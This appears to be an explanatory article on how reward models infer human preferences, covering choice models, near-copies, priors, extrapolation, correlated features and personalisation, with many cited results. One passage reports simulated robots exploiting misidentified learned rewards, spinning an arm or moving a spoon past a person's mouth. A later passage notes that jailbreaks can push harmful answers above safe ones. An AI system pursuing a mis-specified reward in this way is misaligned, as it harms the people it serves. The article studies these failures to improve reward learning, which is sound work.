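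Later alternatives address other faults in the standard model. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) allows for people who consistently make the same mistake, and it updates its predictions as it observes their behaviour. It predicted real behaviour far more accurately than the Boltzmann rule, but the reward was known, so the result doesn't directly show that the model infers rewards better.

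Developers usually assume that people compare two short stretches of behaviour by adding up the rewards within each. On that assumption, people would prefer a car speeding towards a wall to one that escapes a crash with a scrape, because the first car hasn't lost anything yet. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) assume instead that people judge how far each stretch departs from the best decisions, and this predicted real preferences better in a grid-world task. So even when the options are fully recorded, developers still have to interpret how people compared them.

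### Near-copies among written answers

Language-model developers mostly avoid the duplicates problem by showing people two answers at a time. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show that longer lists can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose 60% of people want one type of answer and 40% want another. If the list has two answers of the more popular type and one of the other, the first two get 30% of choices each and the third gets 40%. The fitted model scores the less popular type higher by ln(4/3), or 0.29. With one answer of each type, the model correctly scores the less popular type lower, by 0.41.

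Xu and colleagues reproduced this with answers about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. They had GPT-4 play the annotators, who chose GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in around 70% of test cases. When each list contained three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, accuracy fell below 50%.

Comparing answers in pairs doesn't remove the problem completely. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that near-copies in a dataset can change the scores when annotators disagree. If people compare every pair equally often, the standard method ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others, so copying an opponent gives that opponent more influence on the average. Suppose an answer wins 80% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with another. Its average is 55%,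 but adding three copies of the stronger rival lowers it to 40%. If everyone followed a single Bradley–Terry model, enough data would lead to the true scores even with the copies.

Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-copies then split a weight between them, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. They tested this on descriptions of Paris that a language model had written and judged. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under standard fitting, but hardly affected the weighted scores. They built this case to illustrate the problem and make no claim about how common it is.

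The weighting needs its own assumptions about which answers are possible and how to measure the distance between them. Bandwidth is also a difficulty in related methods. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), which applies inverse-density weights to AI tests, finds that an exact copy adds no weight and a near-copy of a single isolated test adds (1 − k)/(1 + k), or a third when k is 0.5. These figures hold for a fixed bandwidth, and re-estimating it after adding the copy can change every other weight. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) gives a case in which an answer shares less weight with a closer neighbour than with a more distant one, because the closer neighbour has copies of its own.

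A more serious objection is that people may care a great deal about a difference that is small by the distance measure. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats preferences among near-copies as mostly minor quirks, and its guarantee for the weighted method requires choice probabilities to change smoothly from one answer to the next. But a medical answer that recommends 50 milligrams looks much like one that recommends 5. In the running example, two answers might also count as near-copies if they differ only in a sentence urging the user to see a professional. If three near-copies share half the total weight and one distinct answer has the rest, a comparison between two copies counts a third as much as one between a copy and the distinct answer. The correction could therefore reduce the influence of the four labels on caution, which are already the scarcest in the data.

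LESS still reflects such differences if the reward can represent them, because e^(R(ξ)) stays in the numerator. If the features leave out what distinguishes the copies, LESS treats them as one option even when people see several. The preference for one of the right-hand paths in the user study may be a small example.

### Options the person could not have chosen

Near-copies give some real options too much weight. A developer may also include options the person never had, or leave out options they did have. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she doesn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes she saw the cheaper ones too will infer that she likes flashy packets and high prices.

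Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in grids containing lava, with 24 trials for each type of mistake. A simulated person chose the best path from one set of paths, and a robot inferred the reward as if the person had chosen from a different set. Regret is the true reward that the robot lost by assuming the wrong set, so negative regret means that the mistake happened to help.

| Robot's assumed set | Could the person choose the best option in either set? | Average regret |
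|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlaps the real set | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlaps the real set | No | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. Freedman and colleagues also prove that expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same option from either set and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. Individual mistakes still do harm, but mistakes in the other direction offset them. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about wrong models of people more generally. The error in the reward can be arbitrarily large in the worst case, but under some assumptions it should be small on average.

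The average of 2.059 in the last row comes largely from a few extreme trials, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In these trials, the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's assumed set, so the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. In the running example, suppose a nurse writes an answer with one unit of caution, and a developer thinks that w_B is equally likely to be +1.10 or −1.10. If the developer assumes that she could have written zero or one unit, her answer raises the probability of +1.10 to 75%. But if the health service requires a warning and her real options were one or two units, she chose the least caution she could, and the probability of +1.10 should fall to 25%.

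Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt, since this makes a partial overlap less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. In their example, a person tries to make a robot arm carry coffee upright but can't control it well enough to avoid spilling some. If the robot assumes that the person could have shown it any path, it learns to spill coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, when the person is perfectly rational, a robot that assumes too many options can at worst become completely confident in a wrong reward, while one that assumes too few can at worst learn nothing.

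One method compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler ones, such as the same movement with small errors or fewer joystick commands. In a test, 10 students taught a robot arm three tasks that the controls prevented them from demonstrating properly. The method estimated the intended reward more accurately than one that assumed every path was possible, and the students preferred it.

The two recommendations suit different situations. Assuming a large set of options does little harm if the person could have done whatever they thought best, but if they couldn't, it makes inability look like preference. The table is consistent with this. When the person couldn't choose the best option, a set that was too large led to a loss of 0.228, whereas the average loss from a set that was too small was 0.04. With only 24 trials per row and standard deviations of about 0.5 to 0.6, that difference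 could be chance. The papers also disagree about confidence. Freedman and colleagues found that small sets tended to make the robot overconfident, while Jonnavittula and Losey prove the reverse for perfectly rational people.

Waiting for people to reveal their limits takes too long. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that a fairly reliable teacher who can either tilt the cup or turn it over has at most a 29% chance of showing the worse option in 50 demonstrations. It is quicker to ask people what they could have done and, if they can't say, to repeat the inference with a smaller and a larger choice set. In the nurse's case, the developer only needs to ask whether she was allowed to leave the warning out.

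## Predicting what a fitted model will say outside its data

Where comparisons are missing, a reward model's score comes from the assumed choice model (including any correction for near-copies), the prior on the weights, the shape of the score function, the chains of comparisons that connect two answers, and the features that occurred together in the data. Developers choose or can inspect all of these, so they can often roughly predict a model's scores where data are sparse before anyone relies on them.

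### Priors and unanimous labels

A prior expresses which weights a developer considers plausible before seeing any labels. It is usually a normal distribution centred on zero. If its standard deviation is s, fitting maximises the sum of the labels' log probabilities minus w²/(2s²) for each weight w. Glickman (2026) points out in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* that this is ridge regularisation, which keeps estimates small by penalising their squares.

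In the running example, a standard normal prior (s = 1) lowers the weight on detail only from 0.41 to 0.40, but it cuts the weight on caution from 1.10 to about 0.5. As a result, the predicted share of people who would prefer an extra unit of caution to an extra unit of detail falls from about 67% to 53%.

Glickman shows that a penalty works much like adding imaginary comparisons in which each option beats the other δ times. For small gaps, a standard normal prior has about the same effect as two imaginary comparisons each way. Detail then wins by 242 to 162 and caution by 5 to 3, which gives weights of ln(242/162) = 0.40 and ln(5/3) = 0.51. The four imaginary comparisons equal the number of real ones for caution but are only a hundredth of the number for detail.

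Glickman also suggests choosing δ by judging how likely an option is to win its next comparison with another after winning their only comparison so far. Adding δ imaginary comparisons each way implies a probability of (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ), which is 60% when δ is 2. A developer who finds 75% more sensible should set δ to 0.5, and w_B becomes 0.85. Centring the prior on zero assumes that people are probably indifferent to caution, which a health service might reject. A normal prior with the same spread but centred on 1 gives a w_B of 1.04.

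Some developers fit without a prior to avoid such choices, but then unanimous labels give no finite estimate. The probability that all four people choose the cautious answer is σ(w_B)⁴, which is 0.29 when w_B is 1, 0.82 when it is 3 and 0.97 when it is 5. It keeps rising as w_B grows, so no finite weight maximises it. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) traces the problem to a hidden prior, because maximum likelihood treats all scores as equally plausible and almost all possible scores are enormous. With the standard normal prior, four cautious answers out of four give a weight of 1.04.

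Unanimity can also occur between groups. When each option has its own score, finite estimates exist only if, however the options are split into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. A set of refusals that always beats a set of harmful answers breaks this condition, even if people disagree within each set. Butler's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes a graph-based procedure for analysing data when some of these estimates don't exist.

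Developers often choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which means fitting the model to part of the data and keeping the setting that best predicts the rest. This would hardly help in the running example, because about 99% of the held-out comparisons would concern detail, and the weight on detail barely depends on the penalty. Glickman recommends plotting predictive performance against penalty strength, because a flat curve shows that many settings do about equally well. The developer's choice of penalty then largely determines the weight on caution.

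### The shape of the function

Suppose all four labels on caution compared an answer with no caution to an answer with one unit, and the health service needs to score an answer with five units. A linear model extends the slope between zero and one out to five. A Gaussian process, another common method, treats the score as an unknown curve and assumes that answers with similar amounts of caution have similar scores. This similarity weakens as the amounts get further apart, so the estimate returns to the prior mean, usually zero, far from the data.

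The table shows the predicted chance that a person will prefer an answer with the given amount of caution to one with none. The Gaussian process's length scale, which determines how quickly similarity fades, is one unit. Its prior for a one-unit step is the same as that of the linear model in the middle column.

| Units of caution | Linear, no prior | Linear, standard normal prior | Gaussian process |
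|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 90% | 73% | 64% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 93% | 56% |

All three columns use the same four labels. The linear models predict that people will prefer five units of caution to one, while the Gaussian process predicts the opposite. Its score falls after about one and a half units because the data run out, not because anyone has shown a dislike of very cautious answers.

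Neural reward models are harder to predict. Their last layer is linear, so it extends the fitted slopes beyond the training data, but those slopes apply to features that the network computes, which come largely from the language model the developer started with. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared 10 leading reward models built on two families of open language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The study ranked words by the reward each model gave them as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

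Llama-based models ranked words about personal achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. On average, the top ten answers of a Gemma-based model included five relationship words and no achievement words, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words. Christian and colleagues recall earlier work in which one developer trained a reward model of each kind on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

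The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction training. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings, and report that the difference was surprisingly durable. But it was moderate, and even the Llama-based models had more relationship words than achievement words among their top answers. One-word answers to such questions are presumably rare in preference data, so the experiment tests the models where data are sparse. The base model may matter less for ordinary answers, where labels are plentiful.

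A developer can also state the rule for extending labels. Ward, Belardinelli and Toni did this in a small maze experiment (*Argumentative Reward Learning*, 2022), where they extended people's choices between two paths to other paths that stayed close to them throughout. This turned 100 human labels into 4,115 and raised accuracy on test comparisons from 79.8% to 84.7%. With 200 human labels, accuracy was about 89% with or without the rule. The rule presumably helped when labels were scarce because nearby paths in this maze deserved similar scores. The same rule would do harm if applied to medical answers that differ only in the dose.

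### Chains of comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model can predict the preference between two answers that nobody has compared if each has been compared with a third. If i beats j with odds a, and k beats j with odds b, the model predicts that i will beat k with odds a/b. In the running example, the odds are 3 for caution and 1.5 for detail, so the predicted odds that caution beats detail are 3/1.5 = 2, or two people in three.

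Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that such predictions become unstable when the preferences in the chain are strong. Suppose that people choose i over j 99% of the time and k over j 98% of the time. The odds are 99 and 49, so the model predicts that i will beat k 67% of the time. If the first figure is 99.9% instead, its odds are 999 and the prediction rises by 28 percentage points, to 95%.

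Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this effect has no limit. For any number M, there are preferences so strong that the prediction changes more than M times as fast as one of the probabilities behind it. When those probabilities are 99% and 98%, it changes about 22 times as fast. The proof covers any model in which the choice probability rises smoothly with the gap between two scores and approaches 0 and 1 at the extremes, so switching from Bradley–Terry to a similar model doesn't remove the effect.

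The instability is easier to understand in terms of scores, where a preference of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6 and one of 99.9% to a gap of 6.9. That difference is large but hard to detect from labels. Even if the true rate is 99%, i will win all of 100 comparisons with j about 37% of the time. If people compare i with j and k with j 100 times each, and i wins 99 times and k wins 98, the model predicts that i will beat k 67% of the time. One more loss for i would make the prediction 50%, and one fewer would leave no finite estimate of the gap between i and j. A prediction based on 200 labels can therefore be about as fragile as the one based on the four labels on caution.

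A prior keeps the estimate finite, but the choice of prior matters even with plenty of labels. Suppose i wins all 400 comparisons with j. A standard normal prior on the gap gives i a 98.9% chance of winning the next one, while a prior that adds two imaginary wins for each side gives 99.5%. The two priors are almost the same for small gaps, but they differ for a gap this large, and the difference affects predictions about other pairs. If k beats j 98% of the time, i's predicted chance of beating k is 64% with the normal prior and 80% with the imaginary wins.

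How often this matters depends on the reward model. If the two known probabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, Xu and Kankanhalli's formula implies a rate above 10 in only 0.3% of cases. But when they ran two public reward models on 8,552 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave the human-chosen answer at least a 99% chance of winning in 21% of cases, while a smaller, older model did so in only 2%. The Nemotron model also gave the human-chosen answer a chance below 5% in 14% of cases, so many of its strong preferences contradict the labels.

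In one of Xu and Kankanhalli's examples, a user asks for a poison that would make someone ill without killing them. Nemotron gave the reply "Why do you want to know this?" a 95% chance of beating a short answer that suggested poisonous herbs. When they added a sentence to the reply in which the assistant doubts whether it wants to tell the user, the chance fell to 44%. Against a longer and more harmful answer, the same edit lowered the chance only from 99.9% to 98.2%. The edit lowered the reply's score by about 3.3 in both cases, but a test that used only the more harmful answer would hardly have detected the drop.

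Xu and Kankanhalli also tested whether a language model trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, behaves this way. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on artificial preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In one set of runs, dogs beat cats 99% of the time, cats beat birds between 0 and 100% of the time depending on the run, and no comparison involved both dogs and birds. The trained model's preference between dogs and birds jumped from one extreme to the other after fairly small changes in the data. When dogs beat cats only half the time, that preference shifted roughly in proportion to the change in the data. Some jumps occurred where the theory did not predict them, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in training.

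A developer can reduce the instability by weakening strong preferences, as a prior does, but some preferences ought to be strong, such as the preference for refusing to help a poisoner. Xu and Kankanhalli also prove that models of longer rankings are less sensitive than models of pairs. But their theorem concerns the probability of a whole ranking, so a prediction about two options isn't necessarily steadier. Longer lists also cost more to label, and as the Oppenheimer example showed, near-copies in a list can reverse the inferred preference. All of this assumes that people's choices fit a single set of scores. If people prefer i to j, j to k and k to i, dividing the odds gives the wrong answer even when every label is reliable.

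### Features that occur together

Suppose the more detailed answer in all 400 comparisons on detail had also contained one more unit of caution, and there were no other labels. The data would determine only the sum of the two weights, 0.41. With a standard normal prior on each weight, the model would split the sum evenly and predict a tie between an extra unit of detail and an extra unit of caution. If the prior on detail had twice the standard deviation of the prior on caution, detail would get four fifths of the sum, and the model would predict that the extra unit of detail wins 56% of the time. Another 4,000 labels of the same kind wouldn't change how either pair of priors divides the sum.

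In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyse this problem with a condition from causal inference called positivity. Strict positivity requires every question to have some chance of appearing with every possible pair of answers. No collection of text can meet this requirement, so they replace it with latent positivity, which requires only that every combination of relevant features has some chance of appearing. The features must capture everything about the text that affects people's preferences, and no hidden trait of the annotators may influence both which texts they judge and how they judge them. Under these conditions, people's choices between texts with certain features predict their choices between new texts with the same features.

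These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The original running example violates latent positivity, because no comparison varies detail and caution together, but the additive assumption makes up for it. Real features are often correlated in ways that are harder to avoid. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that complete answers are rarely short, and that questions about work tend to get formal answers.

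The experiment measuring this effect used UltraFeedback, in which each answer has scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. The true reward was defined as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and the preference labels were generated from it. The reward models received only the text and the labels. The training sets differed in how strongly the two scores were correlated. One test used new examples with the same correlation as the training set, and the other used examples in which the correlation was negative.

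| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the third row is the most realistic. On an ordinary test, accuracy would be only 1.5 points lower than with uncorrelated training data, but on the examples that break the pattern it is 4.8 points lower, and guessing would give 50%. Correlation explains only part of the difference between the two columns, because even the model trained on uncorrelated scores does 4.8 points worse on the second test. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also stress that every combination had some chance of appearing, so enough data would separate the two features.

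The people who judge the answers can cause the same problem. Medical experts may ask more technical questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. Their choices alone don't show whether technical questions call for such answers or experts just like them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this with HH-RLHF, where one set of questions has labels for helpfulness and another has labels for harmlessness. They tested each goal on the other set of questions, using synthetic labels that Siththaranjan and colleagues had added in 2024. When each goal appeared in training only with its own questions, accuracy on these swapped cases was just below 55% for all three model designs. Mixing goals and questions in the training data improved all three. The design that did best on the swapped cases used a separate output for each goal and discouraged the network from encoding which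 goal a question came with. Even this design couldn't make up for a complete lack of mixed examples.

Robotics researchers had documented the same failure several years earlier. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks on about 52,000 simulated comparisons in each of three tasks. The learned rewards ordered 93% to 98% of test comparisons correctly, but robots trained on those rewards succeeded at reaching a target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for robots trained on the true reward. The success rates were 60% compared with 99% for feeding a person, and 1% compared with 97% for scratching an itch.

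In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have used the distance. The two are equivalent in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The linear model's slope continues beyond its data in the same way. In the reaching task, high speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the robot learned to spin its arm. The learned reward was far higher for spinning than for successful reaching, which rules out poor training of the robot as the cause.

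Removing irrelevant features such as joint speeds greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It didn't fix the feeding task, because the spoon's position is relevant and the model had used it wrongly. Tien and colleagues worked with simulated preferences and networks that are tiny by today's standards, but larger models and more data don't remove the ambiguity if the data never distinguish between the competing explanations.

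### Asking annotators for their reasons

A label doesn't show which feature decided the choice, but the annotator may be able to explain it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes ReCouPLe, a method that uses short reasons such as "the cube is larger". A language model with fixed weights turns each reason into a vector, and a trainable network does the same for each recorded robot movement. ReCouPLe splits the movement's vector into a part that points in the reason's direction and a remainder, then trains the network so that the first part alone predicts the choice. The strict version also requires the remainders of the two movements being compared to receive equal reward, while the looser version requires only that the first parts account for more of the difference in reward than the remainders do.

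In the main test, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each training task, the larger cube always had the same colour, so a model could predict every label from colour alone. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours. They compared ReCouPLe with a Bradley–Terry model trained on all the tasks without reasons, and with a simpler method that uses the reasons in an extra training objective but doesn't separate out the remainder. The table gives accuracy after the swap, averaged over the tasks.

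| Input and number of training tasks | No reasons | Reasons, simpler method | ReCouPLe, strict | ReCouPLe, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical state, two tasks | 71.0% | 71.0% | 88.0% | 72.0% |
| Numerical state, four tasks | 86.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% | 81.9% |
| Camera images, two tasks | 42.0% | 55.2% | 84.7% | 68.0% |
| Camera images, four tasks | 70.5% | 88.9% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The gains are large with images, where colour is easy to pick up, and small when the input is numerical and there are four tasks. The colour of the larger cube varied between tasks, which probably helped the other methods too. On one of those four tasks, pulling the cube, the strict version scored 86.0%, compared with 91.3% for the simpler method and 90.7% for the model without reasons.

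The looser version did better in a separate image test in which the reasons varied and the background colour was misleading. It scored 79% and 90% on the two tasks, while the model without reasons scored 37% and 23%. Not every label needs a reason. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, the strict version still scored 78% on picking up the larger cube, while a Bradley–Terry model trained on that task alone scored 54%.

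Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their method, ReCouPLe, assumes reliable reasons and that they tested it only in simulation. A program generated both the labels and the reasons, and in the cube tasks the reason always named the right feature. Real annotators may give a reason that sounds good, or may not know why they chose as they did. Someone who prefers a long medical answer because it looks thorough may say it was more accurate. ReCouPLe would then attribute the preference to accuracy, and the developer would have no obvious sign of the mistake.

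### Refitting under different assumptions

Developers can find out which predictions depend on their assumptions by changing the assumptions. They fit the model to the same labels at least twice, each time with different but equally defensible priors, function shapes or feature sets. Then they use each fitted model to predict the winner for pairs of answers from the target distribution, and list the pairs for which the predicted winner changes. They can reuse the few hundred questions and answers they collected to specify the target, and the check requires no new labels.

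The next table does this for three comparisons in the running example. It shows the predicted chance that people will prefer the first option.

| Comparison | Linear, prior s = 1 | Linear, prior s = 0.5 | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more unit of detail, or no change | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| One more unit of caution, or one more of detail | 53% | 45% | 53% |
| Five units of caution, or one | 88% | 69% | 44% |

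The prediction about detail is stable, as expected after 400 comparisons. In the second row, the winner changes with the prior, but the predictions are all close to 50%, so they differ little. The third row is more worrying because one model gives a high probability to a preference that another reverses. Listing the probabilities as well as the winners is useful because it distinguishes these two cases.

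Changing only the strength of the penalty may not be enough. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, found in numerical studies that rankings hardly depended on the size of a small correction that keeps the estimates finite. In the third row above, both linear models pick the same winner, and only changing the model's shape reveals the problem. For a neural reward model, the equivalent change is to start from a different family of language models. Christian and colleagues' results suggest this would alter some rankings. Full retraining takes a lot of compute, but a first version could fit only a new last layer to each family's features, which takes much less.

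When two features almost always occur together, the developer can fit the model twice, leaving out a different one each time. If both versions predict the labels about equally well, the data don't determine the prediction for any pair of answers on which the versions disagree. Predictions on which they agree can still be wrong, since all the versions may share a false assumption. For example, every model in the table assumes that the effects of detail and caution add together, so comparing the models couldn't reveal that people like each one but dislike answers with a lot of both.

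## Inferring the preferences of people with few observations

Training data can be sparse for a group of people as well as for a kind of answer. Hundreds of comparisons about level of detail help a developer very little if the next users are paramedics and only ten of the comparisons came from paramedics. This gap is hard to notice with a standard reward model because its inputs include the question and the answers but not who judged them.

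*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator followed and passing moods.

### What a pooled model learns from people who disagree

A pooled model fits one set of scores to everyone's comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and with every pair of options compared equally often, those scores rank the options by their Borda count, which takes its name from a voting rule:

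BC(a) = (1/m) Σ_b p(a,b).

Here m is the number of options and p(a,b) is the share of people who choose a over b. This is the same average win rate that let near-copies change the ranking in the example from Procaccia and colleagues.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of the customers who give feedback come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly improves the answers for most students but seriously harms those who need the money.

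Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes, the information is worth 10 points to a low-income student, and everyone else loses 1 point from it. (The point values are invented.) Including the information is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average. But the answer that includes it loses 80% of its comparisons, so its fitted score is lower by ln 4, or 1.39. Each student's preference counts equally, whether the student gains 10 points or loses 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always rank options by their average value to people, however many comparisons it has.

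Pooling does rank options correctly if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. Opinions about the Pell Grant break this condition because they vary far more than opinions about most other content. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving strong preferences more weight could be dangerous if it means catering to the people with the most extreme ones. They also warn that annotators can already gain influence under Borda count by misreporting their preferences.

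### Detecting disagreement without knowing who disagrees

Their partial remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of scores. In the simpler version the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An option gets a large σ if it beats strong rivals almost as often as weak ones, since no single score would explain that record. To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate r², the variance of the means divided by that variance plus the average σ². A low r² indicates a lot of hidden context.

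On HH-RLHF, r² was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for both together, although the training data didn't label which half each comparison came from. A second version, which replaces the normal distribution with probabilities for a fixed list of scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower r² revealed the mixture in both versions, but the values differ so much between versions that r² is only useful for comparing datasets under the same version.

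The ranges also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The second version rated the harmful answer above a safe one in 32% of cases when it used average scores, and in 13% when it used the bottom 1% of each range. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%. An ordinary pooled model rated the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases.

A large σ can come from one person's wavering as well as from disagreement between people, because both count as hidden context, and it doesn't identify who disagrees. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that σ also doesn't measure uncertainty from limited data. Suppose 60% of 400 choices favour detail, and ten paramedics' choices are added. If only three of those ten favour detail, the overall share falls to 59%. Nobody could recognise a distinct group from that change without knowing who made each choice.

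### Three estimates for a small group

Suppose the developer records which people are paramedics. The population chooses the more detailed answer 60% of the time, but paramedics chose it in 3 of 10 comparisons. Pooling ignores this difference and gives an estimate of 60% for paramedics, while separate fitting uses only their own choices and gives 30%.

Partial pooling combines the two by using the population to set a prior for the group. A Beta(12, 8) prior works like 20 imaginary comparisons in which detail was chosen 12 times. Paramedics chose detail in 3 of 10 comparisons, so their estimate is (12 + 3)/(20 + 10) = 0.50. If they had chosen it in 30 of 100, the estimate would be (12 + 30)/(20 + 100) = 0.35. With n comparisons, the group's own data have a weight of n/(n + 20), which is one third for 10 comparisons and five sixths for 100.

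The last three columns of the table give the typical (root-mean-square) error with ten comparisons, in percentage points, for three possible true shares.

| Method | Estimate from 3 of 10 | Estimate from 30 of 100 | Error if the truth is 60% | Error if the truth is 50% | Error if the truth is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Separate fitting | 0.30 | 0.30 | 15 | 16 | 14 |
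| Partial pooling | 0.50 | 0.35 | 5 | 8 | 21 |

With ten comparisons, partial pooling beats separate fitting if the group's true share is between about 38% and 78%. Outside that range, the borrowed prior pulls the group's estimate too far toward everyone else's. Ten choices are too few to tell whether the paramedics' true share is in that range. If paramedics were like everyone else, they would still choose detail in three or fewer of ten comparisons about 5% of the time, so a developer with twenty such groups should expect about one to show this result by chance. With 100 comparisons, the chance of 30 or fewer is about one in a billion.

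The strength of the prior should depend on how much groups usually differ. Beta(12, 8) has a standard deviation of about 11 points. If data from other groups suggest a standard deviation of 20 points, Beta(3, 2) is a better fit, and the estimate for paramedics falls to 0.40. The prior's shape also matters. If six groups in ten choose detail 80% of the time and the other four choose it 30% of the time, the average is still 60%. But paramedics, who chose detail three times out of ten, almost certainly belong with the 30% groups, so their estimate is 0.30.

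### Experiments with a few comparisons per person

Reward models for individuals use the same idea with more features. In an early version from robotics, Hejna and Sadigh (*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, 2022) trained a reward model's starting weights on earlier tasks so that it could adapt to a new task from a few comparisons.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each person as a new task. It models a person's reward as a weighted sum of two score functions that everyone shares. It trains the starting weights to work well after a small adjustment, then adjusts only those two weights to fit a newcomer's comparisons. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also fits a newcomer's weights on two to five shared functions. It then uses the model to predict which answers each person would like from a large set of unjudged ones, and trains the model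 on its confident predictions.

The table gives accuracy for people who were absent from the main training and supplied only a few comparisons.

| Study and dataset | People | Comparisons per new person | Pooled model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, PRISM (chatbot conversations) | Real | Those in about three conversations | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| Cai and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Real | 50 | 67.8% | 69.0% |
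| Xu and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Real | 50 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Xu and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | Real | 12 | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| Xu and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Simulated from human ratings | 10 | 63.2% | 71.2% |
| Xu and colleagues, PersonalLLM | Simulated from reward models | 9 | 89.0% | 95.5% |

The gains for real people are mostly small. The exception is the second Reddit row, where a weak baseline probably explains much of the gain. Cai and colleagues' method scores about the same in both papers when it uses the same features (69.6% and 69.8%), but the pooled baseline scores 3.5 points lower in the later paper. Against the earlier paper's stronger baseline, the gain would be about two points.

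The unjudged answers also contribute little for newcomers. Without them, and without the adjustment that makes scores comparable across questions, Xu and colleagues' model still reaches 71.1% on HelpSteer2 and 69.7% on Reddit. In a harder version of HelpSteer2, going from 10 to 50 comparisons per newcomer raised accuracy only from 65.5% to 66.0%. The model has so few weights to fit that the first ten comparisons may determine most of what it can learn about a person.

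Personalising can also make predictions worse. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, compared several methods on simulated users with very diverse preferences. The pooled model was right 90.5% of the time for new users, and all four existing personalised methods did worse. One scored 94.4% for users in its training data and 81.1% for new ones, a gap typical of fitting each person separately.

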